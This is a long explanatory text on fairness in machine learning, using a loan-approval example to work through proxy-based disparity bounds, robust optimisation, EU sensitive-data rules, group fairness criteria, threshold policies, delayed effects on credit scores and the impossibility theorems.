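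The limits come from counting. In North there are 80 members of group A, 20 members of group B and 60 approvals. Group A received at most 60 approvals, and at least 40, because group B has only 20 people who could have received the others. In general, if a share p of a neighbourhood belongs to group A and the lender approves a share q, the share who are both in group A and approved lies between max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q). In South, which has 20 members of group A and 34 approvals, group A therefore received between 0 and 20 approvals.

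Group A therefore received between 40 and 80 of the 94 approvals. If it received 40, group B received 54 and was ahead by 14 points. If it received 80, group B received 14 and was behind by 66. The auditor can report only that group A's approval rate minus group B's is between −14 and +66 points, so the auditor can't tell which group has the higher rate.

Better proxies narrow the range. Suppose each neighbourhood were 95% one group, with 56 approvals in North and 38 in South. The gap would lie between 8 and 28 points, and the auditor could conclude that the lender approves group A more often without knowing anyone's race. Kallus and colleagues prove that the range shrinks to a single number only if the proxies perfectly predict either the group or the outcomes, or if the auditor makes a strong assumption, for example that race and decisions are unrelated among people with the same surname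 and address.

The researchers tried the method on 14,903 mortgage applications, using county and income as proxies for race. All the ranges contained the true gap, but they were wide and all included zero. The method did better in a study of 4,891 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner, which tested whether an algorithm identified patients who needed a high dose equally well in each racial group. Genetic variants that predict both race and the right dose made the ranges much narrower, but lenders have no equally good proxy.

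Wide ranges may protect discriminatory lenders, since a regulator can hardly act on a gap of somewhere between −14 and +66 points. But a single figure would be precise only because of an assumption that the lender could reasonably dispute. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) suggests that a compromise may be possible. Its bounds consistently contained the true value, and the average over all the possibilities they allowed was close to it. However, the tests covered only one fairness measure and a few variables, and the true value is not guaranteed to lie near the middle of the range.

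### Protecting groups without naming them

A developer may also want to prevent a disparity without measuring it first. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where loss measures how wrong a prediction is, so a small group with high losses barely affects the result. If the groups were known, the developer could minimise the loss of the worst-off group instead. For cases where the groups are unknown, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues proposed distributionally robust optimisation as a substitute in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018).

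The method considers every way of giving some people in the data more weight and others less, up to a limit, and trains the model for the worst of them. Let P be the distribution of the data, Q a reweighted version and ℓ(θ; z) the loss of a model with parameters θ on person z. The developer chooses θ to minimise

max over Q of E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)], subject to D(Q‖P) ≤ r.

D is the chi-squared divergence, the average squared difference between each person's new relative weight and 1. If every group makes up at least a share α of the data, where α is at most one half, setting the limit on D to r = (1/α − 1)² allows all the weight to be placed on any one group. No group's average loss can then exceed the worst-case loss, so reducing the worst-case loss limits the average loss of every group. For groups of at least 20%, r is 16. The developer must choose the minimum group size, but doesn't need to know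 who is in the groups or how many there are.

In practice, the developer picks a cut-off η, ignores losses below it and minimises the average squared excess above it. With η = 0.5, a person with a loss of 0.4 contributes nothing, one with a loss of 0.6 contributes 0.01, and one with a loss of 1.5 contributes 1.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested this on an autocomplete tool trained on tweets in African-American English and standard American English. They asked 1,000 online workers to retype tweets with the tool's help, then used their answers to simulate users staying or leaving over time. For the minority dialect, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would keep using the tool rose from 0.7 to 0.85, with only a slight decline for the majority. However, the workers were assigned a dialect and may not have spoken it themselves.

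The method's weakness is that bad data can also cause high loss. Suppose a credit bureau wrongly records a default for a borrower with excellent finances. The model predicts repayment, so the loss on this record is very high. Training then gives the record extra weight, as it would for a neglected minority. Statisticians normally make a method robust by giving such outliers less weight, whereas this method gives them more. An adversary could exploit this by planting false records.

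Hashimoto and colleagues themselves call the approach unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the people it protects may not be the groups known to suffer discrimination. It also does not measure the gap between those groups, so a lender could not use it to answer a regulator who asks how large the gap is.

### European rules on sensitive data

All these methods are substitutes for recording the attribute, which European law restricts to prevent organisations from misusing the records. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids processing "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Exceptions include explicit consent and, under Article 9(2)(g), processing that a law permits for reasons of substantial public interest. Sex and age are not special categories, so a European lender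 can compare men with women more easily than ethnic groups with one another.

Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act gave permission of this kind to providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop them. They could process special categories of data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Credit scoring counts as high-risk, but a bank that bought its scoring model from another company was only a "deployer", which the article did not cover.

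The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted Article 10(5) in July 2026 and moved the permission to a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and both providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. These added groups may use the data only where strictly necessary, and only to look for bias likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

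The same safeguards apply to every organisation. It may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively. It must limit re-use of the sensitive data, pseudonymise it and control who sees it. It may not give other parties access, which appears to make it hard to hire an outside auditor. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first, and keep a record of why it needed the data. The first condition gives some legal importance to the work on guessing the attribute and bounding the gap. A lender that could measure the gap well enough from surnames and addresses would struggle to show that it needed to record ethnicity, while a lender that could only place the gap between −14 and +66 points would have a stronger case.

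Article 4a permits bias checks but does not require those who have newly gained this permission to carry them out. Providers of high-risk credit-scoring systems must look for bias from 2 December 2027 and can already use the permission to prepare. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the EU's data protection authorities wanted to limit the wider permission to cases where the risk from bias was "sufficiently serious". The final text lists kinds of harm but does not use that phrase.

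The GDPR itself may also change under the European Commission's wider package of November 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the data part of the package on 21 October 2026, but the changes were not yet law (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

### The dispute over categories

An institution that is allowed to record race, gender or disability must still decide which categories to offer. Critics object that any fixed list misdescribes people. American forms long counted people of Middle Eastern origin as white, whether or not they or their neighbours saw them that way. A choice between "man" and "woman" has no correct answer for some applicants. The category "disabled" groups a blind applicant with one who uses a wheelchair, although a badly designed website may shut out only the blind applicant. Guessing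 people's race makes the problem worse, because the institution then assigns them a race without asking, using whatever categories the census tabulates.

Categories that are too broad can also hide disparities. Suppose group B consists of two communities with 50 applicants each, and the lender approves 30 from one and 8 from the other. A file that records only "group B" shows an approval rate of 38%, but the communities' rates are 60% and 16%. That 44-point gap is more than twice the gap between groups A and B.

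The reply is that nobody can show a disparity without some categories. Kallus and colleagues leave the acceptable size of a gap to law and ethics, but insist that disparities "must first be measured". A lender that deleted the group column because its labels were crude would still approve 56% of one group and 38% of the other, but the applicants it refused would have lost their evidence of the gap. The example of the two communities supports this reply as much as the objection, since finding the gap between them requires a more detailed category.

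I think the reply succeeds against abolishing categories, but it does not justify any particular list.

Fewer applicants would be misdescribed if they could tick several boxes or describe themselves in their own words. An auditor would still have to sort the answers into groups before comparing approval rates, and the smaller the groups, the more likely it is that an apparent gap between them is due to chance.

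## Group criteria: equal selection, equal error rates, equal meaning of scores

After sorting applicants into groups, an auditor must still decide which rates should match. Most group criteria belong to one of three families. Independence requires the lender to approve every group at the same rate. Separation requires that people with the same outcome, such as those who would repay, be approved at the same rate in every group. Sufficiency requires that people with the same score repay at the same rate in every group.

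Two more rules for the loan example help to tell these families apart. All three rules treat group A alike, approving 48 repayers and 8 defaulters. They differ only in group B:

| | Group A, every rule | Group B, Rule 1 | Group B, Rule 2 | Group B, Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved repayers | 48 of 60 | 24 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Approved defaulters | 8 of 40 | 14 of 70 | 4 of 70 | 30 of 70 |
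| Selection rate | 56% | 38% | 28% | 56% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% | 86.7% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 5.7% | 42.9% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 13.3% |
| Precision | 85.7% | 63.2% | 85.7% | 46.4% |
| Negative predictive value | 72.7% | 90.3% | 91.7% | 90.9% |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 80% | 90% | 66% |

Rule 1 gives both groups the same error rates, Rule 2 the same precision and Rule 3 the same selection rate. With base rates of 60% and 30%, no rule can match the groups on every row. Alves, Bernier and colleagues, in *Survey on Fairness Notions and Related Tensions*, catalogue the criteria that researchers have built from these rates, many of which have several names:

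| Criterion | Other names | What must be equal | Rules that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Statistical parity, equal acceptance rate | Selection rate | Rule 3 |
| Equalized odds | Error rate balance | True and false positive rates | Rule 1 |
| Equal opportunity | False negative error rate balance | True positive rate | Rules 1 and 2 |
| Predictive equality | False positive error rate balance | False positive rate | Rule 1 |
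| Predictive parity | Outcome test | Precision | Rule 2 |
| Conditional use accuracy equality | Sufficiency, for decisions | Precision and negative predictive value | None |

### Equal selection rates

Independence means that the decision is statistically independent of the sensitive attribute: in symbols, Ŷ ⊥ A. For any two groups a and b,

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).

Researchers usually call this demographic parity when it applies to decisions. Independence of the score is a stronger condition, because it requires the whole distribution of S to be the same in each group, so that any cut-off gives every group the same approval rate.

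American discrimination law has a looser version, the four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, credit Feldman and colleagues with turning it into a formula for models. Since the lender approves 56% of group A, it would have to approve at least 45 of the 100 applicants in group B. Rules 1 and 2 both fail, with ratios of 68% and 50%. Because the rule depends on the ratio between selection rates, rates of 90% and 75% pass, while rates of 10% and 5% fail even though they are closer together.

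A lender may reply that a gap in approvals reflects a legitimate difference between the groups, such as how many people have steady jobs. Conditional statistical parity makes room for this reply by requiring equal selection rates only among people who are alike on some legitimate factor R:

P(Ŷ = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | R = r, A = b) for every value r.

Suppose 80 applicants in group A and 40 in group B have steady jobs, and Rule 1 approves 65% of applicants with steady jobs and 20% of those without, regardless of group. It approves 52 + 4 = 56 people in group A and 26 + 12 = 38 in group B. This satisfies conditional parity despite the 18-point gap. But if group B has fewer steady jobs because local employers refuse to hire its members, a lender that treats steady employment as a legitimate factor carries the employers' discrimination into its own decisions.

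The best argument for equal selection rates is that an auditor can check them even when the recorded outcome is biased. Justifying the criterion also requires assuming either that the groups do not really differ in what the lender wants to predict, or that they differ because of injustices the lender ought not to pass on. Friedler and colleagues, whose work Alves and colleagues summarise, call the assumption that groups have no inherent differences "we're all equal" and contrast it with "what you see is what you get", the assumption that the data describe people accurately.

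Even if the premise is true, equal selection rates do not limit which members of a group the lender approves. Hardt and colleagues, following an earlier paper by Dwork and colleagues, object that a lender can choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. A lender that approved 56 applicants from group B at random would satisfy demographic parity, although only about 17 of them would repay. This can happen without ill will, because a model trained on very few applicants from group B will choose badly among them. The resulting defaults might then seem to confirm that group B is a bad risk.

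Demographic parity also rules out perfect prediction when groups repay at different rates. A lender that foresaw every outcome would approve 60 people in group A and 30 in group B. To equalize the approval rates, it would have to refuse people it knew would repay or approve people it knew would default.

### Equal error rates

Separation means that the decision is independent of the sensitive attribute among people with the same outcome, or Ŷ ⊥ A | Y. Hardt and colleagues introduced the version for yes-or-no decisions under the name equalized odds:

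P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Equal opportunity keeps only the condition for y = 1, so it applies to people who would repay but not to those who would default. Rule 2 satisfies it, even though a defaulter in group A is three and a half times as likely to get a loan as one in group B. Predictive equality keeps only the condition for y = 0. A weaker version for scores, called balance, requires repayers to have the same average score in each group, and likewise for defaulters.

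The argument for separation starts from the claim that applicants who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. Perfect prediction always satisfies the criterion. A lender that predicts well in one group but chooses at random in another violates it, because it misses many repayers in the second group. Hardt and colleagues add an argument about incentives. A lender that predicts poorly for a small group may find it most profitable to refuse most of its members, who then lose out because of the lender's ignorance. Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve as large a share of repayers in that group as elsewhere, so its poor predictions cost it money in bad loans until it collects better data.

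All this assumes that the records are accurate and that the recorded outcome is a fair basis for lending. Rule 1 satisfies equalized odds but approves 56% of one group and 38% of the other. It would not address the objection of a critic who blames past injustice for the gap in base rates.

Unequal error rates can also arise when the records are accurate and the lender holds everyone to the same standard. Suppose another lender has a model with only three possible scores, and that the scores are right in both groups:

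| Score | Group A, applicants | Group A, repayers | Group B, applicants | Group B, repayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 36 | 10 | 9 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 80 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 100 | 30 |

The lender approves everyone who scores 90% and nobody else. It approves 36 of the 60 repayers in group A (60%) but only 9 of the 30 in group B (30%). To find out whether a lender is stricter with one group, an auditor has to look at applicants at the margin, right at the cut-off. Error rates average over everyone on either side of the cut-off, so they also depend on how risk is distributed within each group. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

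To raise group B's true positive rate to 60%, the lender could approve everyone in that group who scores 90% or 50%, plus 20 of the people who score 20%. It would then lend to people with a 20% chance of repaying while refusing 40 people in group A with a 50% chance.

Corbett-Davies and Goel found infra-marginality in the Broward County data behind the COMPAS dispute. Police rearrested 21% of the Black defendants and 12% of the white defendants for violent offences. The researchers trained their own model of this risk, which ranked defendants about equally well in both groups. It gave a random person who was rearrested a higher risk than a random person who was not 76% of the time among Black defendants and 75% of the time among white defendants. Yet with a single cut-off, the model flagged a much larger share of the Black defendants who were not rearrested than of the white defendants who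 were not.

The researchers then deliberately made the model worse by merging low-risk and high-risk Black defendants into larger and larger subgroups and giving everyone in a subgroup its average score. This reduced the share of Black defendants wrongly flagged, and the gap closed when the model ranked them correctly only 57% of the time, barely better than chance. So requiring this error rate to be equal does not always encourage developers to seek better data, as Hardt and colleagues had hoped it would. Their full criterion is harder to satisfy this way, since a model that poor would probably also miss more of the Black defendants who went on to be rearrested.

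A policy that hurts a group can improve that group's error rate. If prosecutors began charging Black people with minor drug offences and judges released all of them before trial, the number of harmless defendants would rise but the number of them in jail would not, so the share wrongly detained would fall.

### Equal meaning of scores

Sufficiency means that the outcome is independent of the sensitive attribute among people with the same score, or Y ⊥ A | S:

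P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b) for every score s.

Calibration within groups also requires both sides to equal s, so in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 repay. Without this requirement, a misleading score can satisfy sufficiency. If r is a person's true chance of repaying, the reversed score 1 − r satisfies sufficiency because people who share it repay equally often whatever their group. But a lender that approved the highest scores would be approving the people least likely to repay.

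Predictive parity applies the same idea to decisions and requires only equal precision. Rule 2 satisfies it, since 85.7% of the approved applicants in each group repay. However, a refusal implies a different risk of default in each group, since 73% of the people refused in group A would default, compared with 92% in group B. Calibrated scores do not guarantee equal precision either. If approved applicants in group A mostly score 95% and those in group B mostly score 87%, precision will differ. Precision is an average over everyone above the cut-off, so infra-marginality affects it too.

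The case for sufficiency is that readers can interpret a score without knowing which group the person belongs to. When scores lack this property, people start to correct them by hand. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention anecdotal reports of judges who mentally discount women's COMPAS scores because the scores overstate women's risk. Defenders of sufficiency must also accept that people with equal risk may be treated alike, whatever caused the risk, and that the recorded outcome measures the risk correctly. Hardt and colleagues regard sufficiency as a sign of good prediction and not as a safeguard against discrimination, because a model that uses race purely to predict as well as possible will satisfy it.

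A calibrated score can also ignore nearly everything that distinguishes one applicant from another. Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate this with a bank that scores people by neighbourhood alone. Suppose that groups A and B have 100 members each, and that 80 members of A and 20 of B live in North while the rest live in South. In both groups, 70% of the people in North and 20% of those in South would repay. If the bank ignores income and debts and gives everyone in North a score of 70% and everyone in South a score of 20%, its scores are calibrated in both groups. With a cut-off of 50%, the bank approves 80 people in group A and 20 in group B. It refuses 16 of the 30 people in group B who would repay, but only 4 of the 60 in group A.

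An auditor who checked only calibration would find nothing wrong. Comparing true positive rates would reveal a large gap, 93% versus 47%, but infra-marginality could have produced such a gap even if the lender had not discriminated, so the auditor would have to find out what information the lender had and chose not to use.

### Adjusting a finished model

A developer can equalize error rates without retraining the model. Hardt and colleagues devised a method that changes only how the lender uses the model's output.

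Take a model that produces a plain yes or no. For each group, the lender chooses two probabilities: p, the chance of approving someone to whom the model gave a yes, and q, the chance of approving someone to whom it gave a no. If t and f are the model's true and false positive rates in that group, the new rates are

t′ = pt + q(1 − t) and f′ = pf + q(1 − f).

On a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, the points the lender can reach by varying p and q fill a four-sided region for each group. Two opposite corners are (0, 0), where the lender refuses everyone, and (1, 1), where it approves everyone. The other two are the model's own rates and the rates that result from reversing all its decisions. The lender can satisfy equalized odds at any point inside both groups' regions. Equal opportunity requires a point in each region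 with the same true positive rate.

The lender then looks for the permitted combination with the lowest expected cost. The cost and the constraints are linear in the four probabilities, two for each group, so this is a linear program, which computers solve quickly.

The method has an odd result when it is applied to Rule 2 and the lender regards refusing a repayer and approving a defaulter as equally bad. The way to satisfy equalized odds with the fewest mistakes is then to leave decisions in group A unchanged and make worse ones in group B. The lender uses a lottery to refuse one in 26 of the people it would have approved in group B and to approve two in 13 of those it would have refused. On average, it approves 24 repayers and 14 defaulters there, exactly as Rule 1 does. Ten more people in group B get loans that they will not repay than under Rule 2.

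A lender with a full range of scores can satisfy equal opportunity without a lottery by setting a separate cut-off for each group. Equalized odds usually still requires a lottery for applicants whose scores fall between two cut-offs. It also limits accuracy for every group to what the model achieves for the group it predicts worst. For either criterion, the lender needs only aggregate figures on scores, groups and outcomes. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the original scores are close to the best possible, the adjusted rule is close to the best rule that satisfies the criterion.

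They tried the method on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, covering Asian, Black, Hispanic and white Americans. They imagined a lender that profits from anyone with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, and calculated how much of the maximum profit each rule would keep:

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs chosen only for profit | 100% |
| One cut-off for all races | 99.3% |
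| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one cut-off for all races, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. Demographic parity reversed this disadvantage, while equal opportunity removed it at less than a quarter of the cost. These percentages are only illustrative, because the researchers counted a default on any of a person's accounts. The 18% default rate at a score of 620 uses this measure, but only about 2% of people with that score default on a given new loan. The researchers chose the broader measure because it makes the differences between the criteria easier to see.

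### One cut-off for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a decision maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using the sensitive attribute if it helps, and then apply one cut-off to everyone rather than equalize any of these rates. If preventing a violent crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, a judge should detain defendants whose risk is above 50%. A judge who followed any other rule could switch to a single cut-off and detain fewer people without increasing crime.

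They argue that using one cut-off for everyone often serves both the individual groups and society overall. Most victims of violent crime know their attacker, so a defendant's community suffers much of the harm both when a judge jails a harmless person and when a judge releases a dangerous one. Suppose the best cut-off for the Broward County defendants is a 25% risk of violent rearrest. To detain harmless defendants at equal rates in both groups, judges would have to use cut-offs of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. The first would be too strict and the second too lenient, and people in Black communities would suffer from some of the additional crime.

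*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues, 2019) measures how far a model departs from this ideal by the share of people who get a different decision from the one that a single cut-off on their true risk would give them. In simulations and on two public datasets about incomes and medical expenses, this share usually rose as the researchers tightened a group criterion. The true risks in the public datasets are unknown, so the researchers substituted estimates from a model trained on all the features.

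The single-cut-off view depends on true risks, which real decision makers do not know. Suppose two defendants are each 40% likely to commit an offence, but police would arrest the first for it half the time and the second three quarters of the time. An accurate model of arrests gives them risks of 20% and 30%. A judge with a cut-off of 25% then releases the first and jails the second, although both are equally likely to offend. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this problem, known as label bias, and call it perhaps the most serious obstacle in the field.

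Unrepresentative data cause further problems. Courts across the United States have used a risk assessment tool built from the records of 452 defendants in Ohio. Lenders observe repayment only for the loans they made. Biswas and colleagues conclude that in such cases the ideal may remain purely theoretical unless someone collects a representative sample. One remedy is for lenders to approve a small fraction of applicants at random.

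Corbett-Davies and Goel also allow for different cut-offs when a decision would harm some people more than others. Jailing a single parent, for instance, may do more harm than jailing someone without children.

None of this is a reason to prefer equal error rates, because an auditor has to calculate them from the same faulty records. When the records are good, I think the argument for a single cut-off is stronger than the one for equal error rates, provided that the lender also uses the information it has. That condition is needed because the neighbourhood lender also applied one cut-off to everyone. When the records are bad, an auditor can compare only selection rates, and can't tell from them whether the lender approved the right people.

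### Effects on borrowers over time

A loan also changes the borrower's prospects. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled what happens to credit scores after one round of lending. They assumed that a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default, and that refused applicants keep the scores they had. For someone whose chance of repaying is ρ, the expected change from getting a loan is

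75ρ − 150(1 − ρ),

which is positive only if ρ is above two thirds.

With these numbers, Rule 2 raises the average score in group B by (24 × 75 − 4 × 150)/100 = 12 points. Rules 1 and 3 approve more people in group B than Rule 2 does, but they lower the group's average score, by 3 points and 25.5 points respectively. Group A's average score rises by 24 points under every rule.

As a lender approves a larger share of a group, the group's average score first rises, because the early loans go to safe borrowers, then falls, and eventually ends up lower than if the lender had approved nobody. Liu and colleagues call this pattern the outcome curve. A lender that only maximises profit never approves so many people that the group ends up worse off, provided that a default is worse for the lender than for the borrower, relative to what each gains from repayment. Demographic parity and equal opportunity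 can each raise or lower a group's scores, depending on how risk is distributed, and neither is always better than the other. In some populations, equal opportunity leads the lender to approve fewer people in the disadvantaged group than it would if it only maximised profit.

In a simulation using the 2003 credit scores of Black and white Americans, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers when a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned. Equal opportunity and maximizing profit alone did not. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the rules lowered the average. A lender facing such losses makes few loans to begin with, so demographic parity did not increase lending to Black borrowers enough to bring their average score down.

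The harm in the simulation depends on the assumption that a default lowers a borrower's credit score by twice as much as repayment raises it, and that refusal leaves it unchanged. It also depends on accurate scores. If a lender underestimates how many people in a group would repay, it makes too few loans to them, and a criterion that forces it to make more is less likely to do harm. Liu and colleagues suggest directly maximising the group's gain in credit scores, subject to a limit on lost profit. To do that, a lender would need a reliable model of how loans affect borrowers.

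Later studies have mostly confirmed the warning. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reviews this research and reports that standard fairness methods may fail to achieve fairness in the long term. But lending more to a disadvantaged group can also benefit both the group and the lender. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) starts from the cut-offs that are best for the lender and gradually gives more weight to the approval rate of the worst-off group. Lending to an applicant just below the break-even point costs the lender almost nothing on average. If she repays, her score rises, and the lender's gain from her later loans can outweigh the small initial loss.

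In their simulation with the same kind of credit data, the most profitable cut-off for Black applicants was about 655. They assumed a loss of 150 points for a default and 50 for a refusal, and tried gains of 37.5, 75 and 150 points for repayment. With these gains, cut-offs above about 620, 580 and 550 respectively were mistakes, because some lower cut-off was better for the lender or the applicants and worse for neither. The cut-off for white applicants did not change.

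This is compatible with the earlier result. A lender that loses five times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at a repayment chance of 83%, while borrowers in Liu and colleagues' analysis gain on average from 67% upward. Loans to borrowers with repayment chances between 67% and 83% therefore help the group at a modest cost to the lender, and loans below 67% harm the group.

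The benefit to both sides disappeared when the lender tried to equalize approval rates instead of raising the lower one. The lender raised the cut-off for white applicants from about 600 to 700 and lost more on this much larger group than it gained on the other. Valdrighi and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, followed borrowers for only one round.

A lender's decisions can become more accurate because its borrowers are worse off. In one simulation, a borrower's score could change only by falling after a default. As the lender approved more Black applicants, their average chance of repaying fell, but its later decisions became more accurate because many of those who had defaulted were now so unlikely to repay that refusing them counted as correct.

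## Why the group criteria cannot all hold at once

Each of the three rules in the loan example satisfies some group criteria and breaks others. Better cut-offs would not have avoided this, because arithmetic links the criteria. When two groups have different base rates, making some of their other rates equal makes others unequal.

### Chouldechova's identity

In a group of n people with base rate p, there are np actual positives and n(1 − p) actual negatives. If TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, a rule produces np × TPR true positives and n(1 − p) × FPR false positives. By the definition of precision, there are also (1 − precision)/precision false positives for every true one. Equating the two expressions for this ratio and solving for the false positive rate gives the identity that Chouldechova used to explain the COMPAS dispute:

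FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × TPR.

Rule 2 has a precision of 6/7, or 85.7%, and a true positive rate of 80% in both groups. The middle term, (1 − precision)/precision, is therefore 1/6. In group A, p/(1 − p) is 60/40, so the false positive rate must be 1.5 × 1/6 × 0.8 = 20%. In group B it is 30/70, so the false positive rate must be 5.7%. The ratio between these rates is 3.5 to 1, and no model can change it as long as precision and the true positive rate are each equal across the groups.

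The lender could instead try to equalize precision and the false positive rate, and let the true positive rate vary. But if it approved 20% of the defaulters in group B, or 14 people, it would need to approve 84 repayers to keep precision at 85.7%, and the group has only 30. Even if the lender approved all 30, it could approve only 5 of the 70 defaulters at that precision, a false positive rate of 7.1%. To match that rate in group A at the same precision, it would have to refuse about 43 of the 60 repayers there.

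Chouldechova also calculates how much unequal error rates can lengthen defendants' sentences. If courts added 12 months to the sentence of everyone labeled higher-risk, Black defendants who were not rearrested would serve 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who were not. This calculation uses the false positive rates that ProPublica found, 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants.

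An imperfect rule can still have equal error rates and equal precision across groups if it produces no false positives, though few real tools avoid them entirely. For example, a lender that approved 80% of the repayers in each group and no defaulters would have the same error rates and a precision of 100% in both groups.

### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, balance for actual positives (their average score is the same in each group) and the same balance for actual negatives. All three can hold only if the features predict every outcome perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

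The proof is short. Let y be the average score of actual positives and x that of actual negatives. By the two balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. By calibration, the average score in each group equals its base rate p. That average is also py + (1 − p)x, so

(1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

Suppose a risk score is calibrated within each of two groups. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members with negative outcomes, and y the average score of those with positive outcomes. Suppose also that x and y are each the same in both groups. Calibration implies that a group's average score equals its base rate, so (1 − p)x + py = p. If y = 1, then x = 0 and prediction is perfect. Otherwise, x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). The left side is the same in both groups, so the base rates must be the same too.

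The lender with three possible scores, 90%, 50% and 20%, illustrates the conflict. Its scores are calibrated, but the average score among people who repay is 72% in group A and 46% in group B. Among people who default, it is 42% in group A and 23% in group B.

The theorem holds even when the decision maker knows the true probability for every combination of features, so bad data are not the cause of the conflict. It also holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to judges and loan officers as much as to models.

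When groups have equal base rates, giving everyone the base rate as a score satisfies all three conditions, but such a score is useless because it doesn't distinguish between people. Whether a more informative score can satisfy them depends on the data. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if everyone with the same features must get the same score, deciding whether such a score exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

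### Conflicts between pairs of criteria

Two criteria are enough for a conflict. Matsui Smola and Smola prove the following for groups with different base rates:

| Pair of criteria | Scores that satisfy both |
|---|---|
| Independence and separation | Only scores unrelated to the outcome, such as the same score for everyone |
| Separation and sufficiency | Only scores that reveal every outcome without error |
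| Independence and sufficiency | None |

The first result follows from the formula for a group's selection rate, FPR + p(TPR − FPR), where p is the group's base rate. If both groups have the same error rates, their selection rates differ by the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR). Under Rule 1, this difference is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percentage points. If the error rates stay equal across groups, the lender can close this gap only by approving repayers and defaulters at the same rate.

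The second conflict, between separation and sufficiency, is a version of the 2016 theorem, because separation implies both balance conditions. For the third, between independence and sufficiency, suppose both groups have the same distribution of scores, and people with the same score repay equally often whichever group they belong to. Then the two groups must have the same overall repayment rate, which contradicts the assumption that their rates differ. Even perfect prediction doesn't avoid this conflict, because it violates independence when the rates differ.

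Weaker versions of the criteria can hold together. Suppose the lender keeps Rule 2 in group B, approving 24 repayers and 4 defaulters, and cancels half of the approvals in group A by lottery, leaving the same numbers approved there. Both groups now have a selection rate of 28% and a precision of 85.7%. But half of the refused applicants in group A would repay, compared with a twelfth of those in group B, so full sufficiency still fails. The lender has also turned away 28 people in group A solely to equalize selection rates.

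### Why no checklist is complete

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if the groups' data differ, then no matter which finite set of compatible criteria a lender satisfies, it will fail some other criterion.

Suppose that each group of 100 applicants contains only two types of people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High income, low debts | 50 | 0 |
| High income, high debts | 0 | 50 |
| Low income, high debts | 50 | 0 |
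| Low income, low debts | 0 | 50 |

An auditor who compares incomes and debts separately finds that half of each group has a high income and half has low debt. But a lender that approves only people with both approves half of group A and nobody in group B, because the people with high incomes all have low debt in group A and high debt in group B.

Each group's shares form a vector, (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) for group A and (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5) for group B. Their difference is δ = (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). Each criterion is also a vector, with one number for each type of applicant. The income check is (1, 1, 0, 0), the debt check is (0, 1, 1, 0) and the lender's rule is (1, 0, 0, 0). Multiplying a criterion by δ entry by entry and adding the results gives the gap between the groups, which is 0 for the two checks and 0.5 for the lender's rule. A criterion is satisfied when this gap is 0, which means its vector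 is at right angles to δ.

With only four types of applicant, three well-chosen criteria would be enough to detect any difference between the groups. Real features can take so many values that the space has, in effect, infinitely many dimensions, so a finite list of criteria always leaves some directions unchecked. If δ is not zero and is at right angles to every criterion on the list, the criterion that points along δ must fail. The proof does not use base rates, so the result holds even when they are equal.

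Checking more criteria does help. The researchers needed 2 of the best general-purpose criteria to leave only a tenth of the squared length of δ for Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data, 12 for men and women in a dataset on incomes, and 30 for white and non-white Californians in census data. A single criterion built from the estimated difference between the groups left about 4% or less in each case.

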